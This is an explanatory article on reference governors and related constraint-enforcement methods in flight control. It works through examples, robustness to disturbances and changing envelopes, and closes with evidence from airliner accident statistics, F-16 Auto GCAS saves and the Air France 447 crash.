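The right-hand side is the room that this inequality leaves if the old command stays in place. The quantity that multiplies k on the left is the room that the full change would use. So k is the smallest ratio of room left to room used, capped at 1, among the inequalities that the change brings closer to their limits. Liu and Ossareh (2021), in *Preview Reference Governors*, write out a slightly more general version as a 13-line algorithm with at most one division per inequality.

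The method works because the constraints are convex, meaning that if two commands are admissible from a given state, so is every command between them. The admissible values of k therefore form one unbroken range starting at 0. An obstacle in the middle of a vehicle's path makes the constraints non-convex, since the vehicle can be safe on either side but not in between. *Dynamically Feasible Planning and Control in Complex Environments* (2026) extends the admissible set and the governor to non-convex constraints of this kind.

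### Why the last command stays safe

A governor is of little use if it can reach a state where no command is safe. The scalar governor avoids this by keeping its last command available as a fallback.

Suppose that at time t−1 the pair of reference v(t−1) and state x(t−1) was in the set. By definition, holding v(t−1) from then on satisfies the constraints at every later step. One step later, the system has moved along exactly that predicted path, and the rest of the path still satisfies every constraint. The steady-state margin also still holds, because it depends only on v, which has not changed. The pair of v(t−1) and the new state x(t) is therefore in the set too, so k = 0 is always a valid choice. The governor picks a larger k only after checking that the new pair is in the set, so the same argument applies at the next step. By induction, the constraints always hold, provided the system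 starts with a command known to be safe.

Control theorists call a set *positively invariant* if a system that starts inside it never leaves. Here the invariant set consists of pairs of reference and state, with the reference held constant. The region inside the V-n diagram is not positively invariant.

The argument relies on the system moving exactly as the model predicted. *Constraint Enforcement via Reference Governor in Dynamic Mode Adaptive Control* (2026) explains that the argument works for a fixed prediction model with a suitable invariant set, but that an adaptive controller keeps changing its model as it runs. Holding the last command is also "safe" only in the sense that it satisfies the listed constraints. An aircraft that holds its last heading may still fly into a mountain that no constraint describes.

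### The first step, and the rest of the move

The object is at rest at 0, the last command was 0, and someone requests 0.5. The limit on acceleration leaves 0.1 of room, and the full request would use 0.917 × 0.5 = 0.4585. The ratio is

0.1 / 0.4585 ≈ 0.218

The speed limit also leaves 0.1 of room. The full request would produce a peak speed of about 0.2, so this limit alone would allow a k of about 0.5. The position limit would allow the whole request. Acceleration is the tightest constraint, so k is 0.218 and the governor passes on a target of about 0.109.

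A tenth of a second later, the object is moving at 0.01. The damping term in the control rule subtracts a little from the acceleration, so the target can be larger. The same calculation gives a target of 0.127, then 0.147 at the next step. The target keeps rising by about 0.02 per step, just fast enough to hold the acceleration at its limit.

After 0.7 seconds, the speed has reached 0.07 and the target about 0.26. The speed limit is now the tightest constraint, although the object is still well below it. If the target stays where it is, the speed will climb to exactly 0.1 about six steps later, and any higher target would push it past the limit. The governor therefore sets k to 0 and repeats its command for about half a second. When the speed reaches 0.1, the governor starts to move the target again, keeping it about 0.18 ahead of the object so that the speed stays constant. At 3.8 seconds,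 the object is at about 0.32 and the governor can pass on the full 0.5. From then on, it leaves the command unchanged, and the original controller brings the object to rest.

Garone and colleagues contrast this behaviour with that of a low-pass filter. The governed object travels along the edge of its constraints, first at full acceleration and then at full speed, which a simple filter rarely achieves. A filter's output also approaches the request but never reaches it, whereas a governor passes on a constant, admissible request in full after a finite time. If the requested target is impossible, such as 1.5, the governor settles at the closest permitted value, which is 0.99 with a 1% margin.

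The governor still limits the command slightly more than necessary. At full acceleration the object could have reached its speed limit in 1.0 seconds, but with the governor it takes 1.3. The delay arises because the governor's calculation assumes the command will stay constant forever, even though the governor will recalculate it a tenth of a second later. This assumption guarantees a fallback, but it rules out a brief, strong command followed by a weaker one.

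### More freedom costs more computing

Using a single k can also be too restrictive when the system has several targets, because it scales every requested change by the same fraction. If a pilot requests new pitch and flight path angles, and only the pitch change would break a limit, the scalar governor holds back both changes. A vector governor avoids this by choosing a separate fraction for each target.

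A command governor drops the fractions and searches all the admissible references for the one closest to the request:

minimise (v − r)ᵀQ(v − r), with the pair (v, x) in the tightened set

The matrix Q expresses how much a deviation in each target matters. Choosing the command means solving a quadratic program, which takes more computation than a few divisions. If the system has only one target, the command governor offers little advantage, since all the admissible values lie on the same line. It is still easier to start up, because it can find a safe command if one exists, while the scalar governor must begin with one already known to be safe.

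A designer may care more about one target than another. In *Prioritization Schemes for Reference and Command Governors*, Kalabić, Chitalia and colleagues (2013) simulated an F-16 that receives a pitch angle and a flight path angle as targets, with limits on its elevator and flaperons. Their governor tries to grant the higher-priority target in full and reduces the other one first. Giving pitch priority makes the aircraft more manoeuvrable, while giving the flight path priority makes it follow a desired trajectory sooner. The set of safe commands is the same in both cases, so the constraints do not determine which target to reduce.

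The extended command governor plans a command with a constant part and an added part that fades over time, and optimises both, rather than assuming the whole command stays constant. This can speed up the response and let the system recover from more states without breaking a constraint. In a study that Garone and colleagues describe, a scalar governor and an extended governor each kept a car from rolling over by adjusting its steering and brakes. The extended governor could recover from a much larger range of states but needed more computing.

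Model predictive control, or MPC, offers still more freedom. It plans a series of control actions over some period, carries out the first, and plans again from the new state. MPC usually replaces the existing controller, while a governor leaves that controller in place and adjusts only its target.

| Method | What it chooses at each step | Calculation in operation |
|---|---|---|
| Scalar governor | One fraction for all targets | At most one division per inequality |
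| Vector governor | One fraction per target | Small quadratic program |
| Command governor | The targets themselves | Small quadratic program |
| Extended command governor | The targets plus an addition that fades | Larger quadratic program |
| Model predictive control | A series of control movements | Usually the largest optimisation |

Garone and colleagues point out that these methods overlap. Mathematically, a governor is a special kind of MPC that plans only one move but checks its consequences almost indefinitely into the future. The extended command governor becomes an MPC controller with one common choice of the fading part. Many MPC controllers also only set targets for simpler controllers below them.

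Liu and Ossareh compared the governors' computing times on a laptop, using a simulated robot arm whose angle had to stay within 45° of its centre position. The scalar governor took an average of 0.68 microseconds per step. A command governor that also planned for the next 25 values of the requested angle took 6.3 milliseconds, about 9,000 times as long. Much of that gap comes from the 25 extra values, so the gap between the basic versions would be smaller. But the arm's controller runs every 10 milliseconds, and this command governor used more than half of that time.

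The paper's own design, the preview governor, took 31 microseconds, between the other two. It is given the upcoming requests, so it can let a large command through if the request will soon drop again. But it applies one k to the whole planned series, so a problem later in the series can hold back a harmless command now. In one simulation, the preview governor kept the arm's target away from a safe request of 0° for about a tenth of a second because a request for −69° lay ahead. An extended version fixed this by trying several preview lengths and using the one that allowed the largest k.

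The amount of computation matters because many controllers run on cheap processors. Kolmanovsky and colleagues report a case in which a governor limits the current drawn from a fuel cell so that the cell doesn't run short of oxygen and its air compressor stays within safe conditions. Describing the admissible set took 325 inequalities. Engineers removed the nearly redundant ones and shrank the set a little to compensate, which left 62 and cut the arithmetic from 10,100 operations per step to 1,650. On a production microcontroller, the calculation took 1.3 milliseconds of each 10-millisecond cycle.

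The simplified set is no longer positively invariant, so at some steps the governor may find no k that satisfies the shorter list. It then repeats the last command. This is still safe because the simplified set lies inside the full one, so the last command also satisfied the full list when the governor chose it, and the full set is invariant.

A governor can also be combined with MPC. Some machine tools have a fast, short-range stage mounted on a slow, long-range one, and the slow stage must keep up well enough that the next point of the pattern stays within the fast stage's reach. The governor chooses how many points of the pattern to release in the next period, slowing the work where necessary, but it cannot change the pattern itself because that would spoil the part. In simulations that Garone and colleagues present, an MPC controller that planned only one step ahead met all the constraints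 when combined with this governor.

An engineer who already has a good controller may have reasons besides speed to choose a governor over MPC. Replacing the controller means tuning the new one and showing that it is stable and fit for certification. A governor lets the engineer keep the old controller, which behaves exactly as it did in its original tests whenever k is 1.

### Where the method came from

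Kapasouris, Athans and Stein developed the idea at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, where Kapasouris completed his doctoral thesis on it in 1988. In a March 1988 report, they introduced an "error governor", which scales down the difference between target and measurement before it reaches the controller. It suited aircraft that are stable without a controller. In a July report, they adapted the method for unstable aircraft by moving the adjustment outside the feedback loop, to the reference, and named the device a "Reference Governor".

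Their governor worked in continuous time and controlled how fast the reference could move towards the request. They defined a function that gave, for every combination of state and current reference, the largest control movement that would ever follow if the reference stayed where it was. Wherever this function was below the limit, the reference could jump freely. At the limit, it could move only at speeds that did not increase the function. Later authors would call the set of combinations within the limit an admissible set.

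The governor in the 1988 method had to compute the function while it ran, because it had no short list of inequalities to check. Simulating ten seconds of F-16 flight took 15 to 16 hours on a Macintosh 512K. Kapasouris and colleagues recommended the method only where the aircraft or its controller was unstable, because the error governor was much easier to compute.

In 1991 Elmer Gilbert and Kok Tin Tan published the theory of maximal output admissible sets for linear systems. They showed when a finite number of inequalities describes such a set and how to compute them, so most of the computation could be done during design instead of in flight. The first governor to use these sets multiplied the request by a fraction, v = k × r, and kept no record of its previous command. According to Garone and colleagues, researchers abandoned it because the command could oscillate. Its successor, which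 moves the command from its last value towards the new request, as in the formula above, became the standard scalar governor in the mid-1990s. Alberto Bemporad, Alessandro Casavola and Edoardo Mosca published a command governor in 1997.

Aircraft remain a common test case. Garone and colleagues describe simulations in which command governors limit the angle of attack of a fighter and a small civil aircraft. Researchers have also tested governors on physical hardware in helicopters and turbocharged cars.

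Researchers have recently tried to remove some of the method's requirements. *Robust Data-Driven Output-Feedback Reference Governor with Quantified Model Uncertainty* (2026) describes a 2023 method by Ossareh that builds an admissible set from recordings of a system's inputs and outputs, without first deriving its equations. The recordings must be free of noise. *Optimization-Free Constrained Control with Guaranteed Recursive Feasibility* (2026) avoids solving an optimisation problem at each step by using barrier functions, which measure how far the system is from its limits. Like the 1988 governor, its method works in continuous time and controls how fast the reference moves.

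## Do the guarantees survive disturbances, modelling errors and a changing aircraft?

The proof that a governor can always fall back on its last command assumes that the closed loop is stable, the model predicts it correctly, the current state is known, disturbances stay within a known bound, and the initial command is safe to hold. An airliner in turbulence with ice on its wings may violate several of these assumptions at once. Control theorists have ways to handle violations of each assumption, but most of them make the governor reject some safe commands.

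### Leaving room for disturbances

A model with one variable shows how the usual repair works. Let x be an aircraft's angle of attack in degrees, v the commanded angle and w a disturbance such as a gust:

x(t+1) = 0.8x(t) + 0.2v(t) + w(t)

In calm air, the angle moves a fifth of the remaining way to the commanded value at each step. Suppose the angle must stay between −3° and 12°, and a disturbance can shift it by up to 0.2° per step in either direction.

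A shift of 0.2° shrinks to 0.16° one step later and to 0.128° the step after that. In the worst case, every disturbance has full strength and the same direction. After k steps, their combined effect in degrees is

0.2 × (1 + 0.8 + 0.8² + … + 0.8ᵏ⁻¹) = 1 − 0.8ᵏ

This comes to 0.2° after one step and 0.36° after two, and it never quite reaches 1°. The governor still predicts the angle as if the air were calm, but it compares the predictions with an upper limit that tightens the further ahead it predicts. The limit is 12° now, 11.8° one step ahead, 11.64° two steps ahead and eventually 11°. The lower limit rises from −3° to −2° in the same way.

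If the angle is 12° and the command is 11°, the largest possible next angle is 9.6 + 2.2 + 0.2 = 12°. The last command therefore remains a valid fallback for any disturbance within the bound.

Garone and colleagues give the general condition as

ŷ(j) ∈ Y ∼ Ŷⱼ for every future step j

where Y is the set of permitted outputs and Ŷⱼ contains every effect that disturbances can build up in j steps. The symbol ∼ means keeping only those points of Y that would still lie in Y after adding any of these effects. Engineers can do this subtraction before the flight, so the governor still only has to check a finite list of inequalities.

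The allowed region shrinks quickly as the disturbances grow. For the example, leaving out the small steady-state margin ε, the figures are:

| Largest disturbance per step | Margin at each limit | Commands allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0° | −3° to 12° |
| 0.2° | 1° | −2° to 11° |
| 0.4° | 2° | −1° to 10° |
| 1° | 5° | 2° to 7° |
| 1.5° | 7.5° | 4.5° only |

Beyond 1.5°, there is no command that the governor can guarantee.

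The margin also depends on how fast the closed loop removes errors. With disturbances of 0.2°, a loop that removes half the error at each step needs a margin of 0.4°, while one that removes a twentieth needs 4°. If errors did not shrink, the margin would grow by 0.2° per step and use up the whole range within 38 steps. A governor cannot make up for a lack of stability, so an unstable loop needs a better controller.

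Choosing the bound takes judgement because the atmosphere has no strict maximum gust. A larger bound covers rarer gusts but reduces manoeuvrability on every flight, including calm ones. A run of full-strength disturbances in the same direction is also very unlikely, so most of the time the aircraft could have used the forbidden degree safely.

### An uncertain state and a bad start

A governor rarely measures the whole state, so it usually relies on an observer. This is a model that runs alongside the real system, with measurements continually correcting it. If the observer's error has a known bound, engineers can subtract that bound from the limits too. An error of up to 0.5° would lower the highest command in the example from 11° to 10.5°.

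A more exact method tracks every state that fits the measurements so far. Garone and colleagues warn that this set becomes harder to describe over time, and that the governor generally has to recompute its admissible set during operation. A fixed error bound avoids this work but forbids more commands. A governor can even operate without measurements, because the effect of the starting state fades in a stable loop, but its margin must then cover every effect that disturbances could have had.

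A gust beyond the assumed bound can break the assumption of a safe start mid-flight by moving the aircraft to a state from which the last command is no longer admissible. A scalar governor may then find no admissible command, while a command governor can still find one if it exists. But Garone and Kolmanovsky (2021), in *Command Governors with Inexact Optimization and without Invariance*, point out that the resulting jumps in the command may be worse than temporarily holding the old one, provided the command does not stay stuck.

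The same paper removes another assumption, that the onboard computer solves its optimisation problem exactly. The modified governor accepts a rough solution v′ only if it is admissible and satisfies

‖v′ − r‖² ≤ ‖v(t−1) − r‖² − ‖v′ − v(t−1)‖²

where the distances use the same weights Q as before. Geometrically, v′ must lie within the ball whose diameter runs from the old command to the request. Otherwise the governor repeats the old command. Garone and Kolmanovsky prove that the constraints still hold and that the command still reaches a constant, admissible request in finite time. The optimiser only has to make some minimum progress whenever the system has nearly settled.

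### When the system is not linear

The classical governor uses a linear model, but an aircraft's lift grows with the square of its speed and falls off after the stall. One solution is to keep the linear model and treat its error as another bounded disturbance. This preserves the guarantee, but the bound has to cover the worst error anywhere in the operating region, so the margin may be large. A less cautious method measures the latest prediction error and assumes it will stay constant. Garone and colleagues report that this has worked well in some applications, but the method does not guarantee that the governor will find an admissible command at the next step.

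If engineers have a good nonlinear model, the governor can use it to simulate the response to the full request. If that response would break a limit, the governor tries smaller changes. This takes more computation, and the engineers must establish how far ahead the simulation has to run to rule out later violations.

Another method replaces the simulation with a Lyapunov function V(x, v), an energy-like quantity that does not increase while the command v stays constant. For each command, designers find a threshold Γ(v) low enough that every state with V(x, v) ≤ Γ(v) satisfies the constraints. Since V cannot rise, a state below the threshold stays below it, and the governor needs only one comparison per candidate command. The *explicit reference governor* avoids searching through candidate commands. It moves the command towards the request at a speed proportional to Γ(v) − V(x, v), so the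 command slows down as the state approaches the threshold.

These methods are usually more conservative than simulation, because the region below the threshold may cover only part of the safe region. Finding a suitable V can also be difficult. Garone and colleagues describe an alternative in which engineers simulate many combinations of state and command offline, then train a classifier to separate safe combinations from unsafe ones. The governor's safety then depends on the classifier correctly labelling combinations that nobody simulated.

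### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function, h(x), is positive inside the safe region, zero on its edge and negative outside. The controller must satisfy

ḣ ≥ −γh

where ḣ is the rate at which h changes and γ is a positive number. (More general versions replace γh with another increasing function that is zero at h = 0.) Far from the edge, h may fall quickly. As it approaches zero, the permitted rate of fall approaches zero too, so a system that starts inside the region stays there.

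To enforce this, a safety filter takes the action u* that the controller proposes and solves a quadratic program:

minimise ‖u − u*‖², subject to ḣ(x, u) ≥ −γh(x) and the actuator limits

The filter leaves a safe action unchanged and otherwise picks the closest action that meets the condition. Unlike a reference governor, which changes the controller's target, the filter changes the controller's output. The aircraft may therefore not do what the controller commanded, so a controller prone to windup needs protection against it.

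Autenrieb (2025), in *Quadratic Programming Approach to Flight Envelope Protection Using Control Barrier Functions*, applied the method to a simulated missile. The missile weighs 453 kg, flies at 914 metres per second in most of the tests and steers with tail fins that can move 30° either way at up to 90° per second. The simulation covers only its pitching motion. Because the fins control the angle of attack mainly through the missile's rotation, the barrier condition has to limit how fast the angle's rate of change can grow:

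α̈ ≤ γ₁γ₂(α_max − α) − (γ₁ + γ₂)α̇

Here α is the angle of attack, and each dot denotes a rate of change.

The actuators must be able to produce the response this condition requires. The aircraft in the first section is at 10°, with a limit of 12°, and its angle is growing by 4° per second. With γ₁ = 2 and γ₂ = 1, the values Autenrieb chose for the missile, the right-hand side is 2 × 2 − 3 × 4 = −8. The filter would have to slow the growth by 8° per second each second, but the aircraft can slow it by only 3° per second each second. The quadratic program then has no solution, so designers must choose γ₁ and γ₂ to suit the available control power. In Autenrieb's tests, several pairs of values kept the missile below a 15° limit, but with the pair 3 and 5, the fins briefly reached their maximum speed.

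The main comparison used a command of 15° and a limit of 10°. With a slow controller, clipping the command at 10° kept the angle within the limit, but the controller followed commands sluggishly. With a fast controller, the angle overshot the limit when the command was clipped but stayed within it when the barrier filter was used. In a longer simulation, the missile accelerated from 100 to 1,500 metres per second while the command repeatedly exceeded the stall and load limits, and the filter enforced both limits throughout.

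Autenrieb then added constant disturbances, including one that pushed the angle of attack up by about 17° per second. The standard filter and both clipping designs failed to keep the missile within its limit. All three also failed when the filter's model had the correct form but the true aerodynamic coefficients differed from it by up to 40%. An extended filter, which steers the missile back whenever h becomes negative, also let it exceed the limit at first but then brought it back. That may be enough for a limit with some margin behind it, such as the onset of buffeting, but even a brief violation of a structural limit can cause damage.

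The study compares the filter with simple clipping but not with a reference governor, which would also have anticipated the overshoot. The study's standard filter did not account for disturbances, so its failure is stronger evidence that filters need to do so than that barrier functions have a particular weakness.

### Learning the model from recordings

Some of the modelling error comes from engineers' equations. Ossareh's 2023 method replaces these equations with noise-free recordings. *Robust Data-Driven Output-Feedback Reference Governor with Quantified Model Uncertainty* allows for disturbances by keeping every model consistent with its recordings.

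Suppose the 0.8 in the angle-of-attack model is replaced by an unknown number a, so that the command's coefficient is 1 − a, and that disturbances never exceed 0.2°. In one recording, the angle goes from 0° to 2.1° under a command of 10°. The command must contribute between 1.9° and 2.3° of that change, so a is between 0.77 and 0.81. In another, the angle falls from 5° to 4.15° under a command of 0°, so a is between 0.79 and 0.87. Only values from 0.79 to 0.81 fit both recordings.

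The governor picks one of the remaining models for its predictions and surrounds each prediction with a band wide enough for all the others. The width of the band follows the rule

ρ(j+1) = qρ(j) + β(j) + ω

where ρ is the band's radius, β the disagreement between the models at that step and ω the largest effect of a new disturbance. The factor q bounds how much of an existing error can carry over to the next step under any of the models. A command is admissible if the whole band stays within the limits and ends in a region where it can remain indefinitely. The governor then moves the command as far towards the request as this test allows.

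The guarantee requires q to be below 1, but q may be 1 or more even if the real system is stable. The recordings must also vary enough to confine the model to a bounded set, unless engineers already know limits on the coefficients from another source. Engineers must also supply the disturbance bound, and if it is too small, the procedure may discard the true model. The first command must pass the full test. Even if all these conditions hold, the guarantee covers only the moments when the governor takes samples, and the command may never reach the requested value.

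The paper tests the method on a small simulated system with two outputs and one unknown number, whose true value is 1/3. Four recorded steps narrowed the possible values of this number to between 0.317 and 0.357, and twelve steps narrowed them to between 0.317 and 0.350. For one constraint with a limit of 1, predicting four steps ahead, the remaining uncertainty about the model took up only 0.00015 of the available room. The simplified calculation of the band took up another 0.040. A more exact calculation could therefore have helped a lot there, whereas more data would have helped very little. The outputs stayed within their limits during two runs of twelve updates each, one with bounded sensor errors.

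The method also assumes that the same coefficients apply during recording and operation. If ice forms on the wing after the recording, both the model and the limits may be wrong.

### An envelope that moves

Because ice can lower a wing's stall angle below a fixed limit, the simulated airliner of Lombaerts and colleagues adjusts its limits in flight. An identification algorithm estimates how much lift the wing currently produces at each angle, and the computer uses the result to update the minimum speed:

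V_min = √(2nW / ((C_Lmax − ΔC_Lmax)ρ₀S))

Here C_Lmax is the estimated maximum lift coefficient, ΔC_Lmax an allowance for error in that estimate and ρ₀ the air density at sea level. Similar formulas give the largest load factor, bank angle and climb angle.

The airliner in the earlier example stalls at 120 knots. If ice lowers its maximum lift coefficient by 20%, its minimum speed rises to 134 knots. An error allowance of another 5% of the original coefficient raises it to 139 knots. At 150 knots, ignoring the small contribution of thrust, the steepest bank the wing can support in level flight falls from 50° to 37°, or to 31° with the allowance.

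The control laws enforce the updated limits, and the cockpit display shows the limits on speed, bank angle and vertical speed. The sidestick stiffens near the edge of the envelope and vibrates close to the stall. But the adaptive bank limit does not act below 33°, so a pilot can always bank to 33°, even when that would stall the aircraft.

Seven airline pilots, all qualified on the Airbus A330 and averaging about 9,700 flight hours, tried the system in a moving simulator at Delft University of Technology. They flew with conventional fixed protections and with the new system, and about half used the conventional version first. In one scenario, ice built up gradually during an approach to Amsterdam in gusty wind. In the other, the aircraft met a microburst, a violent downdraught that spreads out near the ground, on an approach to Nice.

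In the icing scenario, the pilots kept significantly larger margins to the limits on angle of attack, speed and bank with the new system. They moved the stick about as far as before but more slowly, and rated their workload as lower. With the fixed protections, one experienced pilot briefly exceeded the true stall angle, noticed the loss of lift and recovered. Less experienced pilots coped less well. Ice had also cut the available bank angle by more than 10°, which the conventional display did not show.

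The microburst scenario showed no objective difference between the two systems. Pilots followed the recovery procedure they had practised in training, whatever the new display showed, but they rated their workload as lower with the new system. The researchers assumed that the aircraft could measure the wind ahead in real time, perhaps with a laser sensor, so this result depends on equipment that was still under development.

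Lombaerts and colleagues acknowledge having too few pilots and repetitions for a full statistical analysis. The pilots also received the adaptive limits, the new display and the stick feedback together, so the trial cannot show which helped. Larger margins might have come mainly from the display, since the pilot whose flight the paper describes in detail chose to fly faster after seeing the reduced limits.

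### What guarantees the estimator

The trial provides little evidence about what happens when the estimate is wrong. In the plots of that pilot's flights with the new system, the bank limit in the control laws is identical to the true limit. A real estimator would have to work out the limit from noisy measurements.

The formula for the minimum speed shows why this is difficult. Its maximum lift coefficient is C_L0 + C_Lα × α_max, where C_L0 is the lift coefficient at zero angle of attack. C_L0 and the slope C_Lα can be estimated from ordinary flight data, because small changes in angle change the lift measurably. The data contain much less information about α_max, the angle at which lift stops growing, unless the aircraft flies close to it. Test pilots find that angle by flying to it with the protections off, which an airline crew with ice on the wings cannot do. The allowance ΔC_Lmax covers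 the error in α_max only if it is large enough.

A more thorough approach is to estimate the dynamic envelope, which is the set of all states that an aircraft can reach from steady flight and return from within a given time. *Safe maneuvering envelope estimation based on a physical approach* (Lombaerts, Schuet and colleagues) estimates this envelope for damaged aircraft and allows for uncertain aerodynamic coefficients. *Effects of Structural Failure on the Safe Flight Envelope of Aircraft* (Nabi, Lombaerts and colleagues, 2018) studies how the envelope changes after structural failures. Both use a mathematical model of the aircraft, so their results can be only as accurate as the model of the damage.

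The calculation also becomes unmanageable as the number of variables grows. A grid with 50 values per variable has about 6 million points for four variables and 780 billion for seven. Yin (2018), in *Envelope Estimation and Protection of Innovative Control Effectors (ICE) Aircraft*, found no earlier implementation with more than four variables. Yin simulated a large sample of flights with extreme control movements and estimated the envelope from the states they reached, which made at least seven variables practical. The aircraft carries the results in a database, but Yin computed them in advance for an undamaged aircraft and left damage to future work.

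The governor's proof can fail even with a perfect estimate, because it assumes that the limits stay fixed. In the one-variable example, suppose the angle and the command are both 11° when the upper limit drops from 12° to 11.5°. Disturbances could carry the angle to almost 12°, so holding the last command is no longer safe. A command governor could switch to 10.5°, but a scalar governor with a request of 12° would have no admissible fraction. If the limit instead dropped to 10°, the aircraft would already be outside it, and no command could prevent the violation.

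A designer can restore the guarantee by adding a margin for how far the limit might fall before the estimator detects the change and the aircraft responds. If ice builds up slowly and the estimator works quickly, a small margin may be enough. Structural damage can move the limit within a fraction of a second, and a margin large enough for that would remove much of the envelope on every normal flight.

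## Do envelope protections prevent accidents?

Airliners with envelope protection lose control in flight far less often than the generation before them, but protection is only one of several things that changed between the generations. Airbus puts the reduction at 89% on its website, without giving the years, accident rates or aircraft it compares. Those details are in Airbus' *A Statistical Analysis of Commercial Aviation Accidents 1958* (2026), a yearly review of accidents to commercial jets that carry more than 40 passengers.

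### What the 89% compares

The review sorts jets into four generations. Generation 3 entered service in 1980 with electronic cockpit displays and computers that manage navigation. It includes the Boeing 757 and 767, the MD-80 and every 737 from the Classic to the MAX. Generation 4 began in 1988 with the A320 and added fly-by-wire controls with envelope protection.

Generation 4 aircraft have had 91% fewer fatal loss-of-control accidents per million flights than generation 3 aircraft, measured over each generation's service life up to 2025. The website's 89% matches the review's figure for hull losses, meaning aircraft destroyed or damaged beyond economic repair. In the ten years to 2025, generation 3 had 0.06 fatal loss-of-control accidents per million flights, or about one per 17 million flights, and generation 4 had none.

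Chance is unlikely to explain that. Generation 4 aircraft made about 21 million flights in 2025, so 100 million over the decade is a cautious estimate. At generation 3's rate, 100 million flights would produce about six fatal accidents, and the probability of none would be about 1 in 400.

### What else changed

The lifetime figures are biased towards generation 4 because more of its flying is recent. Training in crew teamwork became standard only in the 1980s, and formal safety management came later. Airbus itself credits regulation, training and safety culture with a notable part of the industry's improvement. The ten-year figures largely avoid this problem because both generations flew in the same years. But airlines with newer aircraft may also train their crews better or fly to better-equipped airports.

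Better engines and maintenance probably explain less. The review counts an accident as loss of control only if a system or component failure was not the primary cause, so most crashes that begin with a broken part fall into another category. A crash caused by a faulty protection could also count as a system failure, so the loss-of-control count may miss some of the harm protections cause.

Loss of control also became much rarer in aircraft without fly-by-wire. Airbus's last plotted ten-year average for generation 2, from the late 2000s, is 0.34 fatal loss-of-control accidents per million flights, nearly six times generation 3's current rate. The drop came from newer aircraft and more than a decade of other improvements together.

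Runway excursions, in which an aircraft runs off the side or end of a runway, give a rough measure of general safety improvements, because limits on angle of attack and bank do little to prevent them. Their rate fell by 60% from generation 3 to generation 4. If general improvements had also cut loss-of-control accidents by 60%, generation 4's rate for those accidents would be 40% of generation 3's, but it is 9%. Something specific to loss of control would have to explain this further reduction of more than three-quarters, and envelope protection is the obvious candidate. The calculation assumes that general improvements affect both kinds of accident equally, which is a guess. Airbus attributes some of the fall in runway excursions to new energy management systems, so 60% may overstate the general improvement.

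These statistics cannot show whether hard limits are better than soft ones. Generation 4 includes the Boeing 777 and 787, whose pilots can override the protections. The review records no fatal loss-of-control accident for any generation 4 type in the past decade, but Airbus aircraft made 79% of the generation's flights in 2025. If the other aircraft made 40 million flights over the decade, they would have had only two or three such accidents even at generation 3's rate, which is too few for a comparison.

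### A protection added to existing fighters

The US Air Force's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, provides more direct evidence because the Air Force added it to F-16s already in service and investigators assess each event separately. Auto GCAS protects the aircraft from hitting the ground, whereas an airliner's envelope protections guard against stalls and excessive loads.

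According to Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, the software uses the aircraft's position, its performance and a digital terrain map to predict a collision. It waits until the last moment, then rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g. The pilot can override it.

Lockheed Martin credits the system with saving 12 F-16s and 13 pilots since late 2014. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* lists 11 aircraft and 12 pilots saved, presumably as of an earlier date. In 2022 the Air Force counted 12 F-16s and three F-22s saved, and The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Looking to Add AGCAS to Super Hornets and Growlers* (2025) still used those numbers.

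Counting a save requires judging what would have happened without the system. Popular Science's *Two fighter pilots passed out over Nevada last year* describes two F-16 pilots who lost consciousness under high g-forces in 2020, one at 15,800 feet and the other at 17,000. The software pulled one aircraft up at about 2,600 feet above the ground and the other at about 4,000. Both pilots woke during the pull-up and helped with the recovery, but the Air Force Safety Center concluded that their actions alone would have come too late. The Safety Center recorded eight such losses of consciousness across several aircraft types that fiscal year. Nobody was hurt, and the software intervened in only two, so a pilot's loss of consciousness does not by itself show that the software prevented a crash.

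The Safety Center counts all three F-22 events as saves, but Popular Science's *How software saved a stealth fighter jet—and its pilot—from crashing in Alaska* reports that Lockheed Martin considers only one of them definite. The EurAsian Times' *F-22 ‘Disaster Averted’* describes a disputed case from 2016, in which a disoriented pilot was descending over water at 9,400 feet per minute. A warning sounded at 1,540 feet, less than ten seconds from impact, and the pilot pulled up without automatic help. The Safety Center counted this as a save because, without the warning, the pilot would probably have gone below the 1,000-foot minimum or hit the water. The case is therefore evidence for a good alarm but not for taking control away from the pilot.

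The US Navy's experience suggests that warnings are not always enough to prevent crashes, and an unconscious pilot cannot respond to one. The Navy's Super Hornets and Growlers already have a system that warns of approaching terrain and shows the pilot how to avoid it, but crews have still died flying into the ground. Aviation Week's *Boeing F/A-18 Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance Makes Strides* (2025) quotes Navy budget documents, according to which an automatic system could have prevented multiple fatal F/A-18 accidents over the past two decades.

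Air Combat Command reports that the system made 1,670 automatic pull-ups over 103 test flights without a failure. If those tests were representative, the true failure rate is very probably below 1 in 500. But the tally of saves comes from the system's operator and manufacturer, and it counts only benefits. A full assessment would also count any pull-ups that were unnecessary or put the aircraft in danger.

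The F-16 record shows that software can rescue an aircraft whose pilot has stopped flying it, but it provides little evidence about whether software can rescue an airliner whose crew is conscious and making the wrong inputs.

### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, an Air France A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic after more than three minutes in a stall, killing all 228 people on board. *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012), by the French accident investigation authority BEA, reconstructs the flight from its recorders.

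The aircraft was cruising at 35,000 feet with two copilots at the controls while the captain rested. At 2:10:05 the autopilot and automatic thrust disconnected, probably because ice crystals had blocked the airspeed probes. The speed on the left display fell from about 275 knots to 60, and the flight controls reverted to alternate law, which has no angle-of-attack limit.

The aircraft began to roll to the right. The copilot who was flying moved the stick almost from one side to the other and pulled it back, which raised the nose to 11° within ten seconds. The other copilot soon said they had lost the speed readings and mentioned alternate law, so at least one of them had noticed the change.

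As the aircraft climbed, the second copilot repeatedly asked the first to descend. The first copilot lowered the nose. By about 2:10:49 the angle of attack was just under 5°, and the left speed display had been working again for more than ten seconds. Two seconds later, a continuous stall warning began at an angle of attack of about 6°. The crew selected maximum thrust, and the first copilot pulled back again. The aircraft reached about 38,000 feet with its angle of attack at 16°.

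During the next minute, the automatic trim moved the tailplane from 3° to 13° nose-up, where it stayed until the end of the flight. Normal law would have stopped the trimming and prevented the stall.

The captain returned at about 2:11:42. Within seconds, the angle of attack was above 40° and the aircraft was falling at about 10,000 feet per minute. The speed readings became invalid and the stall warning stopped. Pushing the nose down was the correct action, but when the copilot later did so, the angle decreased, the readings became valid and the warning started again. The aircraft hit the water 4 minutes and 23 seconds after the autopilot disconnected, with its nose still 16° above the horizon.

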